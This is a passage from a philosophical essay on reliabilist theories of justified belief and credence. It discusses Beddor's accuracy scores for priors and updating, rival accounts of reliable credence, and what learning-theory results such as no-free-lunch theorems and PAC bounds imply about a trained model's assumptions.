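Lyons makes a more promising proposal in *Algorithm and Parameters*. A process type consists of an algorithm, the step-by-step procedure by which the mind gets from input to output, and the values of psychological variables that affect how it runs, such as attention or drunkenness. Looking up a product in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught at school are different algorithms for multiplying two numbers, even though they give the same results. Jones's numerology and the botanist's recognition of a leaf likewise use different algorithms. The types also aren't so narrow that each covers only one case. Psychologists have no reason to think that we recognize ukuleles and candles by different procedures, so Lyons counts these as one type.

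Lyons separates this question from the question of which range of environments we should use to count a process's successes. For every image, the nurse reads the classifier's answer and believes it. On Lyons's account, all 1,000 of her beliefs may therefore come from one process, and there is no generality problem about her thinking. We still have to decide whether to count the process's successes over all images, over those from old scanners or over those from her hospital. If half of her hospital's images come from old scanners, the classifier will be right there only about 84 percent of the time. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that models often do very well in training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in real use, so a test score may measure reliability over a range of environments that nobody cares about.

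If the nurse knew about the old scanners, she would have evidence against the answer, and we could judge her as we judged Norman. But if nobody has told her, it is unclear what she is entitled to believe, and a better theory of her mental processes won't settle it. (Advocates of computational reliabilism, which a later section discusses, try to say what else a user needs besides an accurate system.)

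Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification. Anyone who reasons that a belief is probably true because a reliable process produced it has to choose one of the process's many types. An evidentialist, too, must say whether a 95 percent record or a 70 percent one is the better evidence about the nurse's image. This removes the apparent advantage of rival theories, but reliabilists still need a way to choose the type.

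### Are the intuitions tuned to human minds?

We approve of Renée, whose perception never works, and disapprove of Norman, whose hunches are always right. An epistemic sentimentalist would notice that people find Renée's way of forming beliefs compelling, but not Norman's. Perhaps when we ask whether someone is justified, we are really asking whether they think like a sensible human being.

Nyrmoon seems to be a counterexample, since many people accept his beliefs although clairvoyance is not a human sense. But as Beddor notes, it is natural to assume that he has used his clairvoyance before and seen it work for others of his species. Our ordinary rule of trusting what has a good record would then make his beliefs acceptable. If we add that he has no such experience, it is much less clear that he is justified.

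Approved-list reliabilism offers another explanation of the same pattern. Our lists contain human ways of thinking because those are the ones whose results we have seen, not because we find them compelling. To separate the two explanations, we need cases where people find a way of thinking compelling but don't think it reliable, or the reverse. Goldman gave one in 1979. Humans may be born with an irresistible tendency to believe certain things, such as that some events have causes, but Goldman thought it unlikely that being unable to doubt something makes every belief in it justified. A fanatic can't doubt his creed either, and that doesn't justify his belief in it. This is evidence against the simple form of sentimentalism, but not against Berry's corrected version, which removes habits that mislead us. The mathoids count in Berry's favour. If we know that their leap to Fermat's Last Theorem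 can't go wrong and still refuse to call it knowledge, our belief about its reliability can't fully explain our refusal.

Goldman could accept much of this, because his paper set out to describe our ordinary standards, which were almost bound to reflect the people who developed them. A bolder reliabilist would apply the theory to our intuitions about justification. Those intuitions developed among people who form beliefs by seeing, remembering and reasoning, and we have had many chances to find out how well they work for such people. We have had none with clairvoyants, so our verdict on Norman deserves less trust than our verdict on wishful thinking. Reliabilists can say this without special pleading, because their argument for the theory relied mostly on familiar cases. But they can then no longer count our approval of Renée as a success for the theory, because her world is even stranger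 than Norman's. They would also have to judge an unfamiliar way of generalizing, such as a neural network's, by its record and not by how odd it seems to us.

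## Scoring prior probabilities by their reliability

Reliabilists judge a process by how often it leads to true beliefs. But a credence, such as 60 percent confidence that it is raining, is neither true nor false, so it can't be counted as a success or a failure. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor replaces truth with accuracy, which is closeness to the truth. On this view, an ur-prior is justified only if it tends to be accurate across relevantly similar situations.

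### Accuracy and reliability

Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading weather forecasts in 1950, and Beddor uses a version of it. If we give a true proposition the value 1 and a false one the value 0, then

accuracy = 1 − (truth value − credence)²

A credence's reliability score is its average accuracy over the relevantly similar situations. Beddor's example has two such situations, one rainy and one sunny.

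| Credence that it is raining | Accuracy if rainy | Accuracy if sunny | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Squaring gives extra weight to large errors, so the confident thinker loses more accuracy in the sunny situation than she gains in the rainy one. To score a whole set of credences, we add up their accuracies in each situation and then average the totals over situations.

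On this view, an ur-prior is justified only if its score is high enough. Goldman was content to leave "high enough" vague, but Beddor conjectures that the threshold is the highest score the thinker is able to reach on the topic, so it varies with both the topic and the thinker. The paper's formula requires a score above the threshold, but this has to mean "at least" the threshold, since nobody can score above their own maximum.

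### Why the best prior matches the frequencies

Suppose that a proposition is true in a fraction f of the relevant situations and that a thinker's credence in it is c. A little algebra turns the average accuracy into

reliability score = 1 − f(1 − f) − (c − f)²

The thinker can affect only the last term, which is zero when c equals f. In the rain example f is 0.5, so the best credence is 0.5, which scores 0.75. The credence of 0.2 did better than 0.9 because it is closer to 0.5.

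To get the best score on every proposition at once, a thinker must match every such fraction, including those for propositions so detailed that they are true in only one situation. If there are ten relevant situations, each must get a credence of 1/10, and every other possibility must get 0. Beddor proves that no other set of credences is as reliable as this uniform distribution over the relevant situations.

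The proof also covers other measures of accuracy if they are strictly proper, meaning that any coherent thinker who uses the measure expects her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. Someone whose credences are uniform over the relevant situations calculates the expected accuracy of any set of credences by averaging its accuracy over those situations with equal weights. That average is the set's reliability score. Since she expects her own credences to be the most accurate, they must have the highest reliability score.

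Some natural measures aren't strictly proper. One of them measures accuracy by distance from the truth, without squaring it. If it rains in eight of ten situations, a credence of 0.8 in rain scores 0.68 on this measure, while a credence of 1 scores 0.8. Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, rejects the measure because it pushes anyone who wants to be reliable towards complete certainty.

The theorem gives a reliabilist reason to obey the laws of probability. Beddor's "incoherent Ina" has a credence of 1 in something true in every situation, but also a credence of 0.1 in its negation. The first credence scores 1. The second scores 0.99, but would have scored 1 if she had been coherent. An incoherent thinker can have some credences that score perfectly, but the whole set never gets the best possible score.

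### Cheese, emeralds and the periodic table

Irrational Ira starts life certain that the moon is made of green cheese. If the relevant worlds resemble ours, that credence scores 0. Lowering it to 0.99 raises the score to 0.02, so Beddor's constraint rules out both credences.

Gruesome priors fail in the same way. If the next emerald is green in every relevant situation, a credence of 0.9 that it will be blue scores 0.19. A counterinductive prior, on which each green emerald makes the next less likely to be green, can be harder to catch, because the fault may appear only when we score the whole set of credences. Suppose two emeralds are both green in half of the relevant situations and both blue in the other half. Ira gives each of these combinations a credence of 0.1 and each mixed combination 0.4. His credence that the first emerald is green is therefore 0.5, as is his credence that the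 second is, and 0.5 is the best credence for each. But his credence that both are green is 0.1 when it should be 0.5, so it scores 0.59 instead of 0.75.

Beddor doesn't need a definition of uniformity to get these results, because the relevant situations determine which patterns a good prior makes probable. Our desire for accuracy also gives the constraint an obvious rationale. Part of the principle of indifference survives too. The best prior is indifferent among the relevant situations, but it doesn't treat worlds ruled by demons as equally likely, so it doesn't lead to scepticism.

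But this view has the awkward consequence that the best prior is certain of anything true in all the relevant situations. If the elements fall into the periodic table in every one of them, the best prior is certain of the periodic table before anyone has done any chemistry. Berry treats the periodic table as a plain example of something we may not assume in advance. People can't be born knowing chemistry, so starting without it doesn't count against us under Beddor's threshold. But a creature born certain of it would meet the standard perfectly, as would the doctoroids who find it obvious that smoking causes cancer. Some reliabilists would accept this, but it is what critics find hard to believe about reliability as a standard.

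### Updating on evidence

According to Beddor, an ur-prior doesn't result from any learning process, so it makes sense to judge it only by its accuracy. That method doesn't work for later credences. Suppose that it is raining in half of the relevant situations and that what you see through the window matches the weather 90 percent of the time. You start with a credence of 0.5 that it is raining, look outside, and see what appears to be rain, so your credence should now be 0.9. But the rule for ur-priors gives 0.9 a score of 0.59, as before, and 0.5 a score of 0.75, so looking outside would seem to have made your credence worse.

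Beddor therefore scores an updating process by how accurate your credence would be after using it in each situation. If you move to 0.9 when it looks rainy and 0.1 when it doesn't, your accuracy is 0.99 in nine cases out of ten and 0.19 in the tenth, for an average of 0.91. If you ignore the window, your average is 0.75. A later credence is justified if it comes from a justified prior by a sufficiently reliable process, where "sufficiently" again means as reliable as any process available to the thinker. This standard also distinguishes two detectives who suspect the butler on the same evidence, one after weighing it and the other after tossing a coin.

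A process that made you certain of every truth would be the most reliable, but nobody can use it. Beddor counts a process as available only if it produces the same credences whenever the thinker learns the same thing. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, among such processes, every coherent thinker expects conditionalization to make her most accurate. Their theorem assumes that she learns only truths and that whenever she learns something, she also learns that she has learned it. The theorem is about what she expects, and her expectations may be foolish. But a process's reliability score is its expected accuracy under the uniform distribution, so Beddor can apply the theorem to that distribution. The most reliable available process is therefore to conditionalize the uniform distribution on your evidence.

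This argument supports conditionalizing on the best prior, which may not be yours. If your prior gives rain a credence of 0.91 instead of 0.9 when it looks rainy, you lose almost no reliability by conditionalizing on it. But Ira's prior is counterinductive, so each green emerald he sees moves him further from the truth. He would be more reliable if he updated as though he had started with an inductive prior. That is strange advice, because he would be responding to evidence with credences he has never had. So the argument supports the usual Bayesian rule only for people whose priors are already good.

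The support also weakens when people can learn something without learning that they have learned it. Miriam Schoenfield showed that the process with the highest expected accuracy is then to conditionalize on "the strongest thing I learned is E" instead of on E. Critics object that this makes people certain of something they may have no reason to suspect. Alexander Meehan and Snow Zhang recover ordinary conditionalization by restricting more tightly which processes are available. Beddor leaves the choice open, and allows that someone who can't do the calculations may be justified in using a rule of thumb if nothing better is available.

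### Ignored testimony and an unchecked gauge

Counterevidence is a good test of the new theory because Goldman's attempt to explain it in terms of reliability ran into counterexamples. In Beddor's example, Art sees a sculpture that looks blue. The curator tells him, wrongly, that it is a white sculpture under blue lights, but Art ignores him. Suppose Art's credence that the sculpture is blue was 0.95 when he first saw it, and his conditional credence given a curator's denial was 0.2. Conditionalization requires him to drop to 0.2, but he stays at 0.95. By the theorems, either he isn't using the most reliable process available or his prior was not fully reliable.

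The same approach seems to work for Dina and Harry, whose cases were counterexamples to Goldman's condition. Conditionalizing on both statements Dina hears restores most of her confidence that the sculpture is red. Harry's prediction of what a sceptic would advise isn't evidence about the tree, so his credence shouldn't change. We no longer need to say which processes they *should* have used, as long as we can say what their evidence is without using epistemic terms.

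The case against Art is less decisive than it looks, because nearly everyone falls short of the ideal in one of these two ways and we need something to distinguish Art from the rest of us. Beddor replies that people who can't conditionalize exactly can still adjust their credences roughly, while Art doesn't adjust his at all. On this reply, the verdict depends on what Art can do.

Jonathan Vogel's Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge that she has never checked. On Monday it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right. She does this every day and concludes on Saturday that the gauge is reliable. Every step seems to use a reliable process, but she has only compared the gauge with itself. Beddor answers that her evidence consists only of the readings. Once she has conditionalized on them, her belief that the tank is full can't further raise her credence that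 the gauge is reliable. If a faulty gauge was just as likely to give those readings, that credence should not change. If the needle pointed to "full" all week while she drove, she might even suspect that it was stuck. Beddor shows that a special rule Jonathan Weisberg had proposed against this kind of reasoning follows from conditionalization.

This blocks Roxanne's argument but still allows her conclusion. If the gauge is reliable in all the relevant situations, the best ur-prior assigns probability 1 to its reliability before she gets into the car. It seemed wrong for her to become confident without a proper check, yet the rule for ur-priors gives the highest score to someone who was confident without even looking at the gauge.

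### Earlier accounts of reliable credence

Dunn had already argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure of reliability. An example adapted from the processes in Dunn's paper shows the problem by scoring three birdwatchers on Beddor's scale.

| What the watcher sees | Credence | How often she would be right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.95 |
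| A red patch, perhaps a cardinal | 0.7 | 70% | 0.79 |
| A blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 0.6 | 95% | 0.83 |

The third watcher is much too cautious, while the second has exactly the right credence for red patches, since some of them are berries. Yet the third has the higher average because of the term f(1 − f), which is larger for unpredictable subjects and doesn't depend on the thinker's credence. Dunn therefore drops this term and measures only (c − f)², which shows how well calibrated the thinker is.

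Beddor's threshold is another solution. The second watcher has the best score anyone could get from red patches, while the third could easily have done better, so only the second is justified. This is the best argument for letting the threshold vary with the topic.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Anyone who has a credence of 0.5 in every proposition they consider, and in its negation, is perfectly calibrated whatever the world is like. Dunn accepts that this person is perfectly reliable but says they lack a different virtue, informativeness. Similarly, someone who sees a tiger running towards them and believes only that there either is or isn't a tiger has a reliable but useless belief.

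Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, is more worried that calibration can reward people for ignoring evidence. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days can announce a 20 percent chance every morning without checking the latest data and still be well calibrated. On Tang's own account, whether a credence is justified depends on its ground, which is the experience or other mental state the person bases it on. Suppose Ida is 90 percent confident that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. Her credence is justified if about 90 percent of the things she accepts from this teacher in this way are true, and if no fuller ground she has would give a different figure.

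Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018), uses the example of a die to show that this last condition is too strict. Two people are 50 percent confident that a die has landed on an even number, because they know that it is fair. One of them then hears that the number is below 4, and separately that it is above 1. The other hears that it is 2 or 3. They now have the same information, and an even number is still 50 percent likely. But given only "below 4", the probability would have been a third, so only the first person fails Tang's condition. Pettigrew proposes that we ask separately whether a credence fits the ground it is based on and whether it fits all the person's evidence. With that change, and with processes defined by their grounds, the same credences are justified on Dunn's account as on Tang's.

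Pettigrew then asks why anyone should care whether their credences match frequencies. The answer, which is close to Beddor's, is that we value accuracy. A credence is justified when, given its ground, it has nearly the highest expected accuracy, calculated with the objective probabilities. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper and changes smoothly with the credence, a justified credence is one that closely matches the objective probability.

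An ur-prior has no ground, so Tang's and Pettigrew's accounts don't apply to it directly. Beddor also notes that all three earlier theories let people have fully justified credences while breaking Bayesian rules.

All these accounts have trouble with credences that aren't exact. Suppose you know only that between 80 and 90 percent of the balls in a box are red. Some philosophers think your credence in drawing a red ball should be spread over that range. Tang, in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, points out that a success rate is always a single number, so it can't match a range. If it only has to fall inside the range, a rate of 50 percent would vindicate a credence of 0.1 to 0.9 as well as one of 0.4 to 0.6. Beddor's score needs exact credences too, and it seems least natural to expect them from someone who has no evidence.

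### A human prior of 0.5 and a model's prior of 0.8

Suppose a proposition, perhaps that a certain kind of compound dissolves in water, is true in 8 of 10 relevant situations. People start with a credence of 0.5 in it, and a learned model starts with 0.8. The human prior scores 0.75 and the model's scores 0.84, the highest possible score.

A reliabilist who set a single threshold of 0.8 for everyone would conclude that only the model's prior is justified. An epistemic sentimentalist could accept the same scores and conclude that the human prior is the justified one, even though the model's is more accurate, if people find a prior of 0.5 compelling and few would start anywhere near 0.8. But if a misleading habit keeps us at 0.5, the version of sentimentalism that removes such habits might bring us to 0.8, and the model's prior would then be acceptable too.

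Beddor's threshold leads to a third answer. If 0.5 is the best that people can manage, their threshold is 0.75 and they meet it. The model meets its own threshold of 0.84. Both priors are justified, though one is more reliable. But if the model could have reached 0.8 and instead starts at 0.7, its prior scores 0.83 and isn't justified, while people's prior still is, despite its lower score. So we need the scores, not Beddor's verdicts, to decide which of two thinkers to rely on.

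This brings the two theories closer together, since human psychology now helps set the standard for people. They still disagree when people could have done better. If we could reach 0.6, which scores 0.80, Beddor would call our 0.5 unjustified, but a sentimentalist might approve of it if we still found it compelling after reflection.

The appeal to ability also threatens the theory's main success. Nobody chooses an ur-prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for Ira to have been able to have a better one. If he was born certain that the moon is made of cheese and can't doubt it, a score of 0 is the best he can do, and by Beddor's rule that is enough to justify his certainty. Tang had raised a similar problem for processes of reasoning. Someone knows that q is false, and that q would be true if p were, but can't infer that p is false, and so has a low credence that it is. Her process may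 be the best she has, but the credence doesn't seem perfectly justified. Asking what other people in her community can do doesn't help, because they may all be equally bad at logic.

For a neural network, "able" is even less clear. With its current parameters fixed, it can only have the expectations it already has, so all its priors would pass. If we allow further training, it could reach a much higher score, so almost no prior would pass. Pettigrew's rule avoids the difficulty by counting a process as available to anyone who has the ground it starts from, whatever their abilities. If a person and a model had the same ground, and it made the proposition 80 percent likely, 0.8 would be the right credence for both. This standard applies to all thinkers, but it is harsh on those who can't meet it.

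### A trained model's expectations are not ur-priors

The comparison so far has treated the model's 0.8 as an ur-prior, but a trained model's expectations result from learning. If they are credences at all, Beddor's rule for updating processes applies to them. The rule for ur-priors could apply only to the biases a network has before training.

To decide whether the trained model's 0.8 is justified, we need to know not only its score of 0.84 but also what the same training would have produced in the other relevant situations, where the data might have been different. If one training method leads to 0.8 in all ten situations, it scores 0.84. Another method uses evidence in the data and leads to 0.95 in the eight situations where the proposition is true and 0.1 in the two where it is false, which scores about 0.996. If the second method was available, a model trained by the first doesn't have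 a justified credence, even though 0.8 was the best possible prior. Two networks may also arrive at 0.8 in different ways, one from good data and one from a mislabelled file, and they then differ as the two detectives do.

An adult's 0.5 is also the product of learning, so it should be judged by the rule for updating, like the model's. It would be unfair to judge the adult by the rule for ur-priors instead, or to compare a newborn's expectations with those of a network trained on much of the internet. Learning theory offers guarantees about how well particular training methods perform over a range of cases, which is close to what the rule for updating requires.

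### Who chooses the relevant situations?

All these scores depend on which situations we count. If we add ten more and the proposition is true in only two of them, the ranking of the two priors reverses.

| Relevant situations | Proposition true in | Human prior of 0.5 | Model's prior of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| All 20 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

A credence of 0.5 always scores 0.75, since it is equally far from the truth whether the proposition is true or false. The model's credence of 0.8 scores higher only if the proposition is true in more than 65 percent of the situations.

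Beddor mentions two ways to choose the relevant situations, without deciding between them. They may be the possible worlds most like the thinker's own, or those in which conditions are normal for using the thinker's faculties. The second option helps with the demon cases. But if a demon deceives Renée in a world that isn't normal, the most reliable prior gives her own world a credence of 0, so conditionalizing could never make her suspect the truth.

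In a footnote, Beddor suggests replacing the sharp boundary with weights, so that situations count for more the closer or more normal they are. The best prior is then the one whose credences equal the weights. But choosing the weights looks very much like the problem of the priors again. Van Fraassen's cube raises the same problem. Beddor's proof assumes a finite number of situations, each counted once, but there are infinitely many sizes of cube, so before averaging we have to decide whether to give equal weight to equal ranges of length or of volume. The reliabilist can say that this depends on how cubes come about near the thinker, such as whether a workshop sets its saw to random lengths. That is a good answer for cubes from a workshop, but not for possible worlds in general.

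A sentimentalist will suspect that human judgment decides which worlds are similar. Someone who thought in terms of grue might see nothing unusual in a world where the unobserved emeralds are blue. If we exclude such worlds because they seem strange to us, our own priors determine which prior scores best. This would also defeat Goldman's aim of avoiding epistemic terms, since "reasonable" is an epistemic term in "the situations that a reasonable person would consider".

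Dunn's less human-centred suggestion is to hold fixed the regularities that are not accidental, such as the laws of nature, and let the accidents vary. In one example, a student asks questions of a professor who lies to every odd-numbered visitor and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. She has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true. But only her place in the queue is accidental, so she is an odd-numbered visitor in about half of the relevant situations, and her process is unreliable. Dunn admits that the distinction is vague, but it depends on how the professor behaves and not on what anyone finds plausible.

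This rule would exclude worlds with different laws, whatever a grue-speaker thought of them. It doesn't specify how widely to let the accidents vary, which often depends on what we want to know. A chemist who works only with the first ten kinds of compound has good reason to ignore the other ten, but a company selling the model to every laboratory does not. Which row of the table matters to them depends on their interests, but finding 0.5 more natural would not make it the more accurate prior in the first row.

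## What learning theory says about a model's assumptions

A prior's reliability score depends on which situations we count. We can't avoid this choice by counting every logically possible situation. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when methods that learn from examples will predict new cases well, shows that no learning method would then be better than any other.

### Four kinds of porridge

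Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain this with bowls of oatmeal. In a smaller version of their example, oatmeal is either hot or cold and either bright or dull, so there are four kinds. You have tried both hot kinds and liked them, and you want to predict whether the cold kinds are tasty too. Each of the two cold kinds is either tasty or not, so there are four possibilities.

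| Cold and bright | Cold and dull | Mistakes by "all porridge is tasty" | Mistakes by "only hot porridge is tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | tasty | 0 | 2 |
| tasty | not tasty | 1 | 1 |
| not tasty | tasty | 1 | 1 |
| not tasty | not tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

On average, each rule gets one of the two cold kinds wrong. No other rule does better, because any prediction about a kind you haven't tried is right in two of the four rows.

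David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. If there are two labels and we give equal weight to every way of labelling the cases, every learning method has an expected error of 1/2 on cases outside its training data. Cross-validation, a standard technique, tests several learning methods on data held back from training and keeps the one that does best. Wolpert argued that it has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

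But the theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in the world we live in, because it gives equal weight to every labelling. That amounts to assuming that the cases we have seen are no evidence about the rest, as equal credence in every sequence did for Carnap's urn. All methods do equally well under that assumption because none of them can learn anything.

Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers unequal weights has to justify them, since for every weighting that favours one method there is another that favours its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weights need justifying too. They also ask what the weights mean. If they are someone's credences, we still face the problem of the priors. If they are physical chances, we need a reason to think that a chance process determines which learning problems arise.

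A weaker result holds without any weights. For every method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. For example, "all porridge is tasty" fails completely in the last row, where "only hot porridge is tasty" makes no mistakes. So no way of generalizing is reliable in every situation, and a reliabilist has to exclude some logically possible situations before anyone can count as reliable. If Beddor counted all four rows as relevant, the best prior would assign a credence of 0.5 to each cold kind being tasty, and eating hot porridge would never change that credence.

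### A guarantee for a limited set of hypotheses

Learners can do much better if they don't have to consider every possibility. Suppose that a learner considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is true, and sees m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will face later. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most

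(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts with a hypothesis that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

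With 2²⁰ hypotheses (about a million), 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is (13.86 + 3.00) ÷ 1,000, or about 1.7 percent.

| Hypotheses | Examples | Highest error rate, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 100 | 17% |
| 2²⁰ | 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 2⁴⁰ | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 70% |

Squaring the number of hypotheses from a million to a trillion less than doubles the limit. But with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, the guarantee is worthless because guessing would do better.

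The formula has no term for human agreement. A million hypotheses we find absurd get the same 1.7 percent as a million we find natural, as long as each set includes the true one. The learner can choose any hypothesis that fits the data, whether or not people would prefer it.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, one of which is that the truth is in H. If it isn't, there may be no hypothesis that fits all the examples, and then the formula doesn't apply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a weaker result for this case. A learner who picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the examples has an expected error rate at most √(ln|H| ÷ 2m) above that of the best hypothesis in H. With the same million hypotheses and 1,000 examples, this is about 8 percentage points. If the best hypothesis is wrong 30 percent of the time, the learner may be wrong about 38 percent of the time.

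The learner must also choose H before looking at the examples. Someone who studies a thousand examples and then writes down one hypothesis that fits them has chosen from all the hypotheses they would have written down if the examples had been different, not from a set of one.

Learning theory requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from envelopes processed by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Sterkenburg mentions in *Values in machine learning* that they noted the network failed on writing styles missing from the training set. Theorists assume independent examples from a single source partly because this makes the mathematics easier.

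Even when all these conditions hold, the 1.7 percent limit applies only to the average over all cases. A classifier could meet it and still be wrong about every image from a rarely used scanner.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, adds that the 95 percent probability applies only before we draw the examples. Once the learner has chosen a hypothesis, we can say only that a reliable method chose it. For a process reliabilist, that kind of fact justifies a belief.

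The formula also helps separate the user's justification from the model's. Suppose a hospital tests a finished classifier on 1,000 new images and it makes no mistakes. The classifier was fixed before the test, so the set H now has one member. Since ln 1 = 0, the limit falls to 3.00 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent. The hospital needs to know that the test images are like those it will see in future, but it doesn't need to know which hypotheses the network could have learned, or whether anyone would find them plausible.

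### Justification relative to assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use this kind of guarantee to explain how some learning methods can be better justified than others despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses. One such method, empirical risk minimization, picks the hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Its opposite picks the one that makes the most. Given the same manageable set of hypotheses and enough data, empirical risk minimization will come close to the best hypothesis in the set, and its opposite will come close to the worst. We can therefore prove that empirical risk minimization is better than its opposite without knowing which hypothesis is true.

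They call this a model-relative justification, where "model" means the set of hypotheses, not a trained network. An absolute justification would show that a method works whenever any method does, which is impossible once we fix the hypotheses. The justification for conditionalization is also relative, but to a prior instead of a set of hypotheses.

The choice of hypotheses still needs to be justified. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience depends on the principle that nature is uniform. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, Hume was too quick to conclude that because every such inference needs some assumption, they all need the same one. In an example Sterkenburg adapts from John Norton, a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples of that salt do. One sample is enough because the chemist believes that each crystalline substance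 has a single characteristic form. That belief about crystals does not support a similar inference about, say, the weight of the samples.

Berry likewise denies that acceptable priors must have anything deep in common. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that replacing one large assumption with many small ones doesn't remove the need to justify them. They say that if we keep asking for justification, we soon reach assumptions that no machine learning method produced, and we are left with the original problem of induction.

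### Simple hypotheses and simple sets

Sterkenburg argues that learning theory supports a preference for simple *sets* of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses. Machine learning textbooks often recommend simple individual hypotheses and justify the choice by citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations.

The relevant measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way. Consider the intervals between 1 and 100 from the number game. For most pairs of numbers, there are intervals that contain both, only the first, only the second or neither. With three numbers, no interval contains the outer two but leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension of the intervals is therefore 2, whereas the dimension of all possible collections of these numbers is 100. Hypotheses with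 a low dimension can't fit every pattern of labels, so a good fit is stronger evidence. The number of examples needed for a given guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the dimension, and even infinite sets of hypotheses have a guarantee if their dimension is finite.

Learning theory's guarantees don't make a simple hypothesis more likely to be true than a complicated one. How simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language we state it in, and "all emeralds are grue" looks simple in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. Judea Pearl observed in 1978 that the guarantees for sets of simple hypotheses depend only on the sets being small, so an arbitrary set of the same size would have the same guarantees. For example, the set containing only "all emeralds are grue" and the set containing only "all emeralds are green" both have a VC dimension of 0.

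Sterkenburg's means-ends argument is that if we want a strong guarantee, we should express our assumptions as a simple set of hypotheses, as far as our knowledge allows. The qualification matters because a learner's error rate is the error rate of the best hypothesis in the set plus the amount by which the learner falls short of it. A smaller set reduces the shortfall but may exclude every good hypothesis. With only one hypothesis, there is no shortfall, but there is also nothing to learn, and the hypothesis may be wrong about everything. We have to use our knowledge of the subject to judge how much we can safely exclude.

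### Does this favour reliabilism or sentimentalism?

Empirical risk minimization is much like the reasoning Goldman calls conditionally reliable, with the set of hypotheses as one of its premises. But Goldman also requires the premises to be justified, so a reliabilist needs a justification for the set of hypotheses as well as the guarantee.

A reliabilist can supply the other half without the proof that Sterkenburg and Grünwald show to be impossible, because the assumptions only have to come from a reliable process, and nobody has to show that they do. If a biologist's training usually leads her to sets of hypotheses that include a good one, what she learns by using them is justified. "Usually" again means over some range of situations, and the theorems don't determine which range to use.

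Sentimentalists can accept the guarantee too, and propose that H contain the hypotheses people find acceptable. Sterkenburg's view sounds somewhat similar. Following Charles Peirce and other pragmatists, he holds that inquiry begins from beliefs we don't actually doubt, and that we should ask how to improve them rather than how to prove them from nothing. But this advice applies equally to Martians who start from different beliefs. The beliefs he has in mind are also mostly opinions about a particular subject, such as crystals. These opinions come from experience and aren't part of an ur-prior.

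The theorems are therefore compatible with both theories, but they are a little more useful to the reliabilist, because they guarantee a low error rate. If a model's set of hypotheses contains the truth and ours doesn't, the guarantee applies only to the model. A sentimentalist can admit this, as Berry admits that the people of twin earth may have better priors than we do, but then needs some other reason to treat our hypotheses as the standard. Sterkenburg similarly says that if Hume's argument leaves our assumptions without a foundation, social values can't provide one either. Human agreement can't provide one for the same reason, though Berry would reply that we never needed a foundation.

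### Why do large networks generalize?

This is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody writes down a list of hypotheses for them. A large network can represent almost any labelling of its training examples, so its set of hypotheses seems far too big for a useful guarantee.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied a case small enough to analyse in detail. They trained networks to learn a function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The networks were trained on 64 of the strings and tested on the other 64. With all 2¹²⁸ functions in H, the formula above gives a maximum error rate of 143 percent, which guarantees nothing. Yet when the target function was simple, the networks predicted most of the unseen answers correctly.

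Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the network's prior. They set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. Any given simple function came up far more often than any given complex one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while the probability of each one roughly halves. These effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a fairly simple function as a complex one.

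Earlier researchers had found this bias but couldn't change it much, so some other feature of the networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in some networks by drawing their starting parameters from a wider range. After training, both kinds of network fitted all 64 examples. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions fitting the examples did no better than chance, as we would expect from the porridge table. Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones.

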